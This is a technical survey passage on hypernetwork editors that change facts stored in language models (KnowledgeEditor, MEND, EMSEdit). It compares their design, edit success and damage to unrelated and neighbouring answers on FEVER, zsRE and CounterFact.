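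### Removing the gradient

De Cao and colleagues also trained a version of the editor without gradient information. It took about ten times as long to train on FEVER and didn't converge on zsRE, where it never exceeded 75% success or 50% retain accuracy.

The gradient shows which weights affect the probability of "Windhoek" as the capital of Namibia, and in which direction. This information is hard to get from the text of a correction. Without the gradient, the editor has to learn from examples how a sentence about Namibia relates to tens of millions of individual weights. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even the full KnowledgeEditor uses the gradient poorly, because it chooses the mask without the gradient as an input.

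The ablation may have narrowed the range of possible updates as well as removing the gradient information. If De Cao and colleagues simply dropped the gradient term, the remaining update was a gated bias, which has rank one for every matrix. The failure on zsRE could then come partly from this restriction, and the result doesn't separate its effect from that of the lost information.

Recent hypernetworks can produce a weight change without a gradient at the time of the update. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 309-million-parameter hypernetwork to turn a document into a weight change for Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The frozen base model first processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes the numbers produced at each layer as its input. For each matrix it edits, the hypernetwork outputs two thin matrices whose product is a change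 of rank 8, or higher for long documents. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the changed model answered questions without the passage and reached 82.5% of its score with the passage.

So the 2021 failure doesn't show that a hypernetwork needs a gradient for each edit. Charakorn and colleagues gave their hypernetwork several times as many parameters as KnowledgeEditor, a higher-rank output, and an input that reflects how the base model processes the text. Their hypernetwork also has a different task, which is to supply new information from a document, and its training objective has no control set for keeping unrelated answers unchanged.

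In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) also predicted low-rank changes directly from written facts, using hypernetworks of 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied teaching a model a large, fixed collection of facts and excluded editing individual facts. *HiEdit*, a current editor, still starts from the fine-tuning gradient.

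### Size, training cost and the weights left alone

KnowledgeEditor has 54 million parameters when it edits BERT-base and 67 million when it edits BART-base, about half as many as the model being edited. Nearly all of KnowledgeEditor's parameters are in the networks that predict the vectors. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has four 768 by 768 attention matrices and two 768 by 3,072 feed-forward matrices. With the default sizes in Mitchell's code, the networks for these 72 matrices would have about 52 million parameters.

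The editor never changes the base model's bias, layer norm or embedding weights. Biases are numbers that the model adds after a matrix multiplication, layer norms keep the numbers passing between layers on a similar scale, and embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens and their positions. Changing the embedding of "Namibia" would affect every input that contains the word.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, reused the architecture but reported larger editors, with 92 million parameters for RoBERTa-base (a close relative of BERT) and 105 million for BART-base. Both figures are 38 million higher than those of De Cao and colleagues. The editor has its own table of token embeddings, which would have 50,265 × 768 = 38.6 million entries for the vocabulary that RoBERTa and BART use. The two groups therefore probably built editors of the same size,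 but only Hase and colleagues counted the table.

Hase and colleagues trained their editors on a single graphics card in 5 hours for FEVER and 9.5 hours for zsRE. De Cao and colleagues needed one day for FEVER and three days for zsRE on four smaller cards. An editor has to be trained once for each base model, since it doesn't transfer to another. Fine-tuning needs no such preparation, so training an editor makes sense only for someone who expects to make many edits.

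### How often one update succeeds

KnowledgeEditor's 94.65% success rate on zsRE was for a single update, with targets the model already ranked among its likely answers. Hase and colleagues retrained the editor on their own split of the data and used it to replace wrong answers with correct ones. It succeeded 99.98% of the time on FEVER, where each answer is true or false and only one replacement is possible, but 84.73% of the time on zsRE.

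The choice of target explains only part of the ten-point difference on zsRE. Hase and colleagues tested their own editor with both kinds of target, and it succeeded 97.41% of the time with answers from the model's list and 94.46% with correct answers. Ordinary gradient descent, with its settings tuned for each dataset, installed the correct zsRE answer 99.36% of the time, so there would be little reason to train an editor if installing one answer were all that mattered.

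Mitchell and colleagues also retested KnowledgeEditor, averaging its scores over the edited input and its rewordings. It scored 0.95 on FEVER and 0.98 on zsRE. It scored only 0.25 when the edit had to make distilGPT-2, a small text generator, continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens. They suspect that a rank-one mask and a rank-one bias are too restrictive for a target with so much content. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.29 on the same task, so KnowledgeEditor's learned rescaling gave no advantage. On models with more than 2 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor's edits failed almost completely.

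### Repeating the update

If the first update doesn't install the target, the editor can try again. De Cao and colleagues tested a loop that computes a new gradient on the partly edited model, applies another update, and stops when the model gives the target answer or after 100 attempts. In symbols, each pass is

$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} + g(x, y, a, \theta^{(k)}; \phi),$$

where $\theta^{(k)}$ stands for the weights after $k$ passes, and appears inside $g$ because the update depends on the gradient at those weights. As Hase and colleagues write the loop, $x$, $y$ and $a$ stay the same throughout. The vector $h$ therefore stays the same too, and so do the mask, the bias and the gate. Only the gradient changes between passes, while the same bias goes in again each time.

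| | FEVER: success | FEVER: retained | zsRE: success | zsRE: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 98.80% | 98.14% | 94.65% | 98.73% |
| Repeated until success | 100% | 97.78% | 99.23% | 97.79% |

The loop fixed every failed edit on FEVER and most of those on zsRE, and retain accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. The whole drop comes from the 1.20% of FEVER edits and 5.35% of zsRE edits that needed more passes, because the loop does nothing further to edits that succeed the first time. If every edit counts equally in the average, the extra passes changed about 30% of control answers for each repeated FEVER edit and about 18% for each repeated zsRE edit. Anyone using the loop can see which edits were repeated, and those are the ones to check against a control set before keeping them.

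One possible cause is that De Cao and colleagues used the loop only at test time. Training limited the divergence caused by a single update to the original weights, but later passes start from weights that have already changed, and their effects add up. Hase and colleagues therefore used the loop in training as well. In their zsRE tests, going from one to five passes at test time raised success by more than three percentage points. Training with the same number of passes added only about half a point more, so most of the gain came from the extra passes at test time.

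## Rewriting the gradient's factors: MEND and larger models

KnowledgeEditor rescales the fine-tuning gradient without taking it as input. Mitchell and colleagues built an editor that does, called MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition). The full gradient of a large matrix is too big to feed into a small network, but the gradient for a single token can be written as two vectors.

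### One token's gradient is two vectors

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $u$ by a weight matrix to give $z = Wu$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output entry $z_i$, and raising the weight by a small amount raises $z_i$ by $u_j$ times that amount. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the error signal that backpropagation passes back to the layer. The chain rule then gives

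$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \delta u^\top.$$

This is an outer product, so each entry of the matrix is one number from $\delta$ times one number from $u$. If the layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the gradient has $10^8$ entries, but an editor can take the $2 \times 10^4$ numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ as input instead without losing any information.

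A text with several tokens has one such pair per token, and its gradient is the sum of their outer products. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the new outer products, so its update can have a rank of 10 or even 100, depending on the length of the text.

The two vectors also have different effects on the edited layer. Suppose an editor replaces them with $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$ and subtracts $\alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$ from $W$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. For any input $v$, the layer's output then changes by

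$$-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u \cdot v).$$

The vector $\tilde\delta$ sets the direction of the change, and the dot product $\tilde u \cdot v$ sets its size for each input $v$. The change is zero for an input at right angles to $\tilde u$.

For example, take $u = (1, 0)$, $\delta = (2, -1)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose an unrelated question gives the layer the input $v = (1, -1)$. An ordinary gradient step changes the output by $(-0.2,\ 0.1)$ for both inputs, since $u \cdot u$ and $u \cdot v$ are both 1. If the editor replaces $u$ with $\tilde u = (1, 1)$, the output for $u$ changes by the same amount as before, but the output for $v$ doesn't change at all. The update to the weights is

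$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

KnowledgeEditor's formula can't produce this update. The second column of the gradient is zero, so it stays zero after masking, and the bias can only move all the weights in a column in the same direction.

### How MEND makes an edit

The user first chooses which matrices MEND may edit. Mitchell and colleagues chose feed-forward matrices near the output. In BERT and GPT models, they used the last three layers. BART and T5 have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer, so they used the last two layers of each. Editing the attention matrices in the same layers instead worked less well. On GPT-J, a text generator with 6 billion parameters, edit success fell from 0.88 to 0.54.

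Each edit then takes five steps:

1. Run the base model on the question and the target answer, and store $u$ for every token at each chosen matrix.
2. Backpropagate the loss on the target answer to get the matching $\delta$ for every token.
3. Normalise $u$ and $\delta$, join them into one vector $z$, and pass it through a small network that outputs a vector of the same length.
4. Split the output into $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, multiply them into a matrix, and sum over the tokens.
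5. Multiply the sum by a step size $\alpha$, which MEND learns for each layer, and subtract it from the weights.

The small network has two stages, each of which adds a correction to its input:

$$h = z + \sigma\bigl(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b) + o_1\bigr), \qquad g(z) = h + \sigma\bigl(s_2 \odot U_2 V_2 h + o_2\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each product $UV$ replaces one large matrix. If $z$ has 20,000 numbers, a full matrix would have $4 \times 10^8$ weights, while two thin matrices of rank 1,000 would have a tenth as many.

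All weight matrices of the same shape share one such network. The feed-forward part of a layer has two matrices of different shapes, so MEND needs only two networks however many layers it edits. Each layer has its own scales $s$ and offsets $o$, so a shared network can treat layers somewhat differently.

Two further choices make the network trainable. The first is to start $U_1$ and $U_2$ at zero, so that both corrections are zero and the network initially returns its input. Training therefore begins with something close to an ordinary gradient step, which already raises the probability of the target. The second is to normalise $u$ and $\delta$ in step 3, because their sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude. MEND shifts and rescales each of their entries to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the training edits.

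For each training edit, MEND also samples a paraphrase and one unrelated input. It makes the edit and then computes

$$0.1 \times \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathrm{KL},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is the loss on the target answer to the paraphrase, and the KL term compares the original and edited models on the unrelated input. Mitchell and colleagues used the weight 0.1 for every model and dataset, so this fixed penalty apparently didn't need careful tuning.

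Training MEND took less than a day on one graphics card, even for an 11-billion-parameter model. Training can take longer on broader data. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025), training MEND and two other editors on a benchmark covering 25 fields of knowledge took about three to seven days per run, on one or two cards.

### The 2021 comparison

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with KnowledgeEditor and with fine-tuning on the single correction. The scores are averages over the edited input and its rewordings, and "generation" is the ten-token continuation task.

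| Base model | Parameters | Task | MEND | KnowledgeEditor | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | generation | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | FEVER | >0.99 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| BART-base | 139 million | zsRE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | generation | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | zsRE | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | generation | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
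| T5-XXL | 11 billion | zsRE | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

MEND was the only editor that worked throughout, but its lead over fine-tuning varied a lot. On T5-XXL, the lead was two points, and neither method noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on other questions. On GPT-J, MEND also did less damage than fine-tuning. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.031 after a MEND edit and by 0.125 after fine-tuning.

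Editable Training, Sinitsin and colleagues' method for preparing the base model for editing, outperformed MEND on distilGPT-2, with an edit success of 0.93 and a smaller rise in perplexity. It needed too much memory to run on the four larger models.

Some of these tests were easy enough for a simple cache to do well on. Mitchell and colleagues tried one that stores the edited question's internal representation and returns the target answer whenever a new question's representation is close enough. With a distance threshold that did about as much damage as MEND, the cache scored above 0.99 on zsRE and 0.96 on FEVER. It scored 0.001 on the generation task, and 0.32 on a harder version of zsRE where MEND scored 0.66. A score of 0.98 on ordinary zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an editor works well.

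### Why KnowledgeEditor failed on the larger models

Besides the rank-one limit and the lack of gradient input, Mitchell and colleagues suggest another explanation, that translating text directly into weight changes is hard. The rank limit could help explain the failures on ten-token continuations, which appear even on distilGPT-2, the smallest model in the comparison. It doesn't explain the T5 results, because those edits came from the same zsRE data on which KnowledgeEditor scored 0.98 with BART-base.

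BART-base and the T5 models differed in fine-tuning as well as size. De Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned BART-base on zsRE, and the edit targets came from the top-ranked answers of a model trained in the same way. Roberts and colleagues had fine-tuned the T5 models on a different question set, so the T5 models' targets were another model's likely answers. Before editing, the T5 models probably assigned those targets a lower probability than BART-base did, which would make the edits harder.

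Mitchell and colleagues, who developed MEND, also ran the comparison with KnowledgeEditor themselves. They used De Cao and colleagues' code with small changes and report one learning rate for KnowledgeEditor, 0.00001, a thirtieth of the original setting. They restricted every editor to the same few layers, while De Cao and colleagues had designed KnowledgeEditor to learn which parts of the model to change. This restriction can't fully explain KnowledgeEditor's weaker results on larger models, since KnowledgeEditor did well on BART-base with the same restriction. A poorly suited learning rate could matter more on a large model than on a small one, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing this.

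In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) retrained KnowledgeEditor and MEND on 10,000 zsRE examples for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. KnowledgeEditor installed the target in 92.4% of edits and MEND in 99.4%. These figures cover only the edited statement, and the test isn't fully independent because Meng and colleagues used the MEND developers' version of KnowledgeEditor. Still, it shows that KnowledgeEditor can work on a model more than ten times the size of BART-base.

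MEND's advantage on long targets is probably real, because it appears on a small model that both editors could handle. The near-zero scores on the larger models are less informative. An architecture that succeeds nine times out of ten at 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to become useless at 2.8 billion because of size alone, so the training setup and the harder targets probably explain part of the gap.

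### Which parts of MEND matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed or simplified one part of MEND at a time:

| Version | distilGPT-2: success | distilGPT-2: rise in perplexity | BART-base: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MEND | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 |
| No normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
| No identity start | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
| No sharing between layers | 0.86 | 0.195 | >0.99 |
| Transforms only $u$ | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
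| Transforms only $\delta$ | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
| Transforms only the shorter vector | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

Normalisation and the identity start are essential on the generation task, and removing either made training about ten times slower, but they made little difference on BART-base. Full MEND scored 0.98 on BART-base in the main comparison and above 0.99 here, so differences of a point or two in the last column mean little.

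Sharing networks between layers barely reduced performance. Transforming only the shorter vector lowered success slightly but more than doubled the rise in perplexity. Mitchell and colleagues see this version as a way to edit models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where $u$ and $\delta$ together approach 100,000 numbers but the shorter one stays near 10,000. It would save memory but make the model's other outputs somewhat worse.

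### Several edits in one update

To make several edits at once, MEND computes an update for each and adds them up. Mitchell and colleagues trained and tested it this way on BART-base with zsRE, alongside Editable Training:

| Edits at once | MEND: success | Editable Training: success | MEND: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
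| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

(The paper's text gives MEND's success at 25 edits as 96%, but its table has 0.89.)

The formula for the change in a layer's output suggests why success falls. With $n$ edits, and one token per edit for simplicity, the output for the first edited input $u_1$ changes by

$$-\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \tilde\delta_k\,(\tilde u_k \cdot u_1).$$

Only the $k = 1$ term is meant for this input. The others are interference, and they vanish only if every other $\tilde u_k$ is orthogonal to $u_1$. With 125 edits there are 124 such terms, and MEND computes each update independently of the others. A later editor, MALMEN, replaces the sum with a least-squares solution that takes all the edits into account.

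### Newer editors and a second step

Later work still uses MEND's factorisation. *HiEdit* transforms the same two vectors and also shares its networks between matrices of the same shape. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the architecture to models that take images as well as text, such as Gemma-3.

MEND itself did poorly in a recent test on models of this kind. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) tried to correct wrong answers about medical images with MEND, and let the edited models generate their answers freely. Single edits succeeded only 18% to 27% of the time on four medical models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank weight change, succeeded at least 95% of the time, so the models could be corrected.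 MEND's success rate was about the same on the smallest model (24%) as on the largest (27%), which suggests that size wasn't the main problem.

MEND computes one gradient at the original weights and makes one update. EMSEdit, short for Efficient Multi-Step Edit, makes a first update, computes a new gradient on the partly edited model, and transforms that gradient into a second update. KnowledgeEditor's loop also recomputes the gradient but keeps the same mask on every pass. EMSEdit's network takes the new gradient as input, so it can adjust the second update to whatever the first left uncorrected.

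EMSEdit also takes both steps during training. For edits that arrive in successive batches, it trains a separate network for each step and gives the second network half the rank of the first. For one large batch, it uses a single network and updates it after each step to save memory.

Dropping the KL term also saves training time. The developers found that computing and backpropagating it took 29% of training time for a large batch and 43% for successive batches in two earlier editors, MALMEN and RLEdit. Training took 0.19 seconds per edit on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with zsRE, compared with 0.67 seconds for RLEdit, which trains an editor for long sequences of edits.

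The main results in *EMSEdit* come from three models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama 3, they compare with the best earlier one-step hypernetwork editor for each setting as follows:

| Test | Editor | Edited inputs | Paraphrases | Unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, 16,384 edits at once | MALMEN | 69.3% | 66.6% | 45.5% |
| | EMSEdit | 84.2% | 80.9% | 49.4% |
| zsRE, 600 batches of 30 | RLEdit | 90.2% | 88.8% | 42.0% |
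| | EMSEdit | 95.4% | 93.9% | 42.2% |
| CounterFact, 8,192 edits at once | MALMEN | 51.1% | 29.6% | 78.4% |
| | EMSEdit | 98.0% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| CounterFact, 400 batches of 20 | RLEdit | 64.0% | 57.6% | 41.7% |
| | EMSEdit | 94.2% | 79.5% | 40.6% |

CounterFact is a set of deliberately false statements that Meng and colleagues built as a harder test. An edit to CounterFact counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if neither is the model's top answer. On zsRE, the last column measures whether the model gives the reference answer to an unrelated question, which is different from retain accuracy.

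MEND scored below 1% on edited inputs in both zsRE tests on Llama 3. This fits the decline that Mitchell and colleagues had measured between 1 and 125 edits, but it is weak evidence of how well MEND makes a single edit.

The second step accounts for much of EMSEdit's gain. With 8,192 zsRE edits applied at once to Llama 3, success on edited inputs was 70.2% with one step, 85.9% with two and 94.6% with four. With 12,000 edits applied in successive batches, success rose from 89.3% with one step to 95.6% with two, then fell to 55.2% with four, while accuracy on unrelated inputs dropped from 43.5% to 16.4%. The developers chose two steps as a compromise, although a second step roughly doubles the time needed to apply an edit.

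They also found that a second step makes better use of scarce training data. In a test of 4,096 simultaneous edits, EMSEdit did better after one training step than MALMEN did after all 39 steps the data allowed.

The gain can come with damage to other answers. On CounterFact with 8,192 edits at once, EMSEdit's score on unrelated inputs was about 21 points below MALMEN's. The second step appears to be one cause, because MALMEN's score on unrelated inputs also fell noticeably on CounterFact when the developers added a second step and kept its KL term. They suspect that the second step makes the model overfit to the new facts. The penalty on weight changes could also contribute, since an $L_2$ limit did badly in De Cao and colleagues' experiments.

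## Whether other answers stay the same

The damage an edit appears to do depends heavily on which other questions the tester asks. De Cao and colleagues chose questions at random, and KnowledgeEditor preserved more than 98% of the answers. A year later, Meng and colleagues trained their own version of KnowledgeEditor and asked about subjects closely related to the edited one. The edited model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the newly installed one for only 6.9% of these questions. The apparent damage also depends on whether the tester counts every changed answer or only lost accuracy.

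### What each measure counts

Besides retain accuracy, De Cao and colleagues report performance deterioration, the relative fall in accuracy:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the edit}}{\text{accuracy before the edit}}.$$

Mitchell and colleagues instead report drawdown, which is the absolute fall in accuracy for question answering and fact-checking, and the rise in perplexity for text generators. They define locality as a low average KL divergence between the original and edited models on randomly drawn inputs.

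| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy | top answers before and after | probability shifts that leave the top answer in place |
| Performance deterioration, or drawdown in accuracy | number of correct answers before and after | wrong answers that turn into other wrong answers, and losses offset by gains |
| Drawdown in perplexity | average fit to ordinary text | large changes to a few facts |
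| KL divergence on random inputs | whole probability distributions | flips between nearly tied answers, and damage to related facts |
| Score on related facts | usually the correct answer and the edit's target | changes to a third answer, and damage to distant facts |

Suppose a question-answering model gets 221 of 1,000 questions right, about the same rate as De Cao and colleagues' BART-base. An edit keeps those 221 answers but changes 300 of the 779 wrong answers to other wrong answers. Accuracy is still 22.1%, so performance deterioration and drawdown are both zero, but retain accuracy is only 70% because 300 of the 1,000 answers changed.

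When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers on zsRE, about 32% of the model's answers to other questions changed, but accuracy fell only from 22.1% to about 21.1%, a relative drop of 4.5%.

A fact-checking model gives one of two verdicts, so every changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes can offset each other, so a small change in accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. Fine-tuning all layers on FEVER flipped 13.05% of verdicts but lowered accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points. If both figures cover the same claims, about 7.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 5.7% from wrong to right.

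An edit can raise accuracy on unrelated test questions. In tests by Hase and colleagues, fine-tuning on one FEVER claim changed 1.2% of the other verdicts and raised test accuracy by 0.22 points. They suggest that the mix of claims could explain the rise, since 73% of the training claims were true, compared with 50% of the test claims. Accuracy fell by 0.18 points on development data, which had the same mix as the training data.

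Mitchell and colleagues suspect a related effect in their T5 models, where drawdown was very low. The models may not have fully learned the question-answering task, so an edit could have acted as a little extra training. Any general improvement of this kind could hide the loss of answers that were correct before the edit.

An edit can do damage that barely changes perplexity, because perplexity depends on the average loss per token. If an edit cuts the probability of one correct name from 0.5 to 0.005 in a text of 10,000 tokens, the loss on that token rises by 4.6, but the average rises by only 0.00046. A perplexity of 20 would increase by about 0.009, less than a third of the rise that Mitchell and colleagues measured after a MEND edit to GPT-J.

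All these measures need a success rate beside them. KnowledgeEditor had a drawdown below 0.001 on T5-XL, where almost all its edits failed.

### Results on random inputs

The table below gives De Cao and colleagues' results, with falls in accuracy as shares of the original accuracy.

| Method | FEVER: retained | FEVER: fall in accuracy | zsRE: retained | zsRE: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
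| KnowledgeEditor | 98.14% | 0.10% | 98.73% | 0.11% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 86.95% | 2.25% | 67.55% | 4.50% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 99.44% | 0.00% | 91.43% | 0.41% |

On both tasks, KnowledgeEditor did better than fine-tuning all layers. Fine-tuning just the first layer preserved slightly more FEVER verdicts, but its edits failed on most paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues also had to compare layers on validation data to find the best one to fine-tune, whereas KnowledgeEditor learned where to make changes.

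Even at a retain accuracy of 98%, an edit changes many other answers. Over the full validation sets, KnowledgeEditor's rates correspond to about 194 changed verdicts per FEVER edit and 351 changed answers per zsRE edit. For fine-tuning all layers, the figures are about 1,360 for FEVER and 8,970 for zsRE.

Most of the FEVER verdicts that KnowledgeEditor changed had been nearly even between "true" and "false". De Cao and colleagues plotted each claim's logit before and after editing. The logit is zero when the model gives "true" and "false" equal probability, and moves away from zero as one becomes more likely than the other. After edits by a KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases, most logits stayed near their original values, and those of the flipped verdicts clustered around zero. Fine-tuning all layers moved the logits much more, even for claims whose verdicts stayed the same.

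When Mitchell and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on GPT-Neo, the rise in perplexity shrank from 0.195 to 0.026, but edit success fell from 0.55 to 0.40. MEND reached an edit success of 0.81 with a perplexity rise of 0.057, so a trained editor can offer a better trade-off than adding the same kind of penalty to each fine-tuning run.

KnowledgeEditor's result on zsRE was much worse in a second test. When Hase and colleagues retrained it and used it to install correct answers, only 71.55% of the other answers stayed the same. Their improved version, trained on real labels with several updates per edit, kept 80.48%, and carefully tuned gradient descent kept 74.73%. On FEVER, the retrained KnowledgeEditor kept 98.28%, almost the same as in the original test.

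Correct answers are harder targets than the model's own lower-ranked answers, which may explain part of the drop on zsRE. Hase and colleagues also selected their zsRE editors by edit success and accuracy on other questions, without considering how many random answers stayed the same. An editor would not have scored lower for changing one wrong answer to another.

### Which answers change

Hase and colleagues found that edits on zsRE left about 96% of correct answers unchanged, compared with about 75% of incorrect ones. They observed that the incorrect answers changed into other incorrect answers, which explains how their improved editor could change almost 20% of answers while lowering accuracy by only 0.29 points.

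A likely reason is that the model was less certain of its wrong answers. Before editing, it gave matching answers to different wordings of a zsRE question 91.8% of the time when its original answer was correct, but only 61.4% of the time when it was wrong. The FEVER logits also fit this explanation, since the model mainly changed its predictions on claims it was uncertain about.

Someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably treat many of these changes as harmless, though they still undo earlier testing of the model.

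Edits also vary widely in how many other answers they change, which an average doesn't show. Hase and colleagues took 10,444 FEVER claims, flipped the model's verdict on each in turn with an ordinary optimiser, and recorded which other verdicts changed. They counted 1.88 million changes, or about 180 per edit. But 5% of the edits changed more than 390 other verdicts, and the verdicts on 5% of the claims each changed in response to more than 1,088 different edits. Which claims affected each other seemed essentially random. These edits didn't use a hypernetwork, so the exact figures may not apply to KnowledgeEditor.

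### Other facts about the same person

Random questions rarely involve the person or place in the edit. To test whether an edit affects more closely related facts, Hase and colleagues built a dataset from Wikidata5m, which contains more than 20 million facts. Each input gives a person and a relation, and the model has to supply the missing entry. The inputs come in pairs about the same person. For example, changing the model's answer about which award Mary Good received shouldn't change its answer about where she was educated.

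| Editor | Random answers kept | Answers about the same person kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned gradient descent | 58.62% | 41.46% |
| KnowledgeEditor, retrained | 53.58% | 40.84% |
| Hase and colleagues' improved version | 63.51% | 47.85% |

All three methods did worse on questions about the same person. The gap was almost 16 points for the improved version, which changed more than half of the answers it should have left unchanged.

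The low scores on random answers are probably partly due to the base model. Before editing, it gave the same answer to both paraphrases in only 25.8% of pairs, so many of its answers were easy to change. This affects both columns, so the gap between them is better evidence than either score alone that an edit damages nearby facts more than random ones.

Mitchell and colleagues give an example of similar damage from MEND. They edited a small T5 model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, and the edited model also named him as the vice president. The original model had given a different wrong name for the vice president, so an accuracy measure would have missed the change.

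### CounterFact and neighbouring subjects

CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' set of false statements, also tests how much an edit changes answers about other subjects. Its 21,919 records typically have two paraphrase prompts, which reword the statement, and ten neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects with the same true answer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the neighbours could include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. After an edit that changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower to another city, its answers for the neighbours should still be Paris.

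The scores compare the probabilities of the true and false answers. After an edit, the false answer should be more probable for the edited statement and its paraphrases, while the true answer should be more probable for neighbours. Meng and colleagues tested edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. They used versions of KnowledgeEditor and MEND trained on Wikipedia text, and trained new versions on CounterFact. They compared these with ROME, their own method, which calculates a weight change without a trained hypernetwork.

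| Editor | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a weight limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on Wikipedia text | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |
| MEND, trained on Wikipedia text | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
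| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The two hypernetworks trained on CounterFact did almost perfectly on the edited statements and very well on paraphrases, but they also gave the false answer for neighbours. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50 on neighbours. For these subjects, the false answer was on average 63 percentage points more probable than the true one after KnowledgeEditor's edits and 70 points more probable after MEND's. ROME's score shows that an edit can carry over to paraphrases without spreading to most neighbours.

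Meng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an edit meant to change Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, the model described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer. After the edit with KnowledgeEditor or MEND, it wrote that Millikan worked in medicine, yet with some prompts it still described Curie's work in physics. After the edit with ROME, it still wrote that Millikan worked in astronomy.

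The zsRE test barely detected this kind of damage. Its unrelated question is a randomly chosen item from the dataset, and the unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly. After editing, every method scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. MEND trained on Wikipedia text scored 24.1%, but the same editor cut the neighbour score on CounterFact from 78.1 to 37.9. The edits in the two tests differed, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it does show that testing with random questions can make a damaging editor look safe.

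The neighbour score doesn't measure whether each preference stays the same after an edit, and the unedited model already preferred the false answer for about 22% of neighbour prompts. The score also compares only the true and false answers. If the true answer has a probability of 0.02, the false one 0.01 and a third answer 0.60, the prompt counts as a success even though the model would give the third answer.

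*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses the two-answer comparison. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) instead requires the expected answer to be the model's top answer, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### Were random control inputs the cause?

The neighbour scores may be poor because the hypernetworks were trained on control inputs that had little to do with the edit. Mitchell and colleagues draw each control input independently of the edit, which they say makes it very likely to be unrelated.

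A MEND edit changes a layer's output for another input $v$ by an amount proportional to $\tilde u \cdot v$. Training on random controls favours edits that keep this product small for typical inputs. But the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower may produce similar values of $v$, so an edit to one can also affect the other even if it barely affects a random question. Meng and colleagues chose neighbouring subjects partly because they expected the model's internal representations of them to be similar.

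Random sampling from CounterFact would rarely supply such neighbours. The dataset averages 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations, so about one random record in 34 would share the edit's relation. Each relation has about 60 different answers. If they were equally common, about one random record in 2,000 would also share the edit's true answer. An editor could therefore learn to give every scientist the new area of work and almost never be penalised for it.

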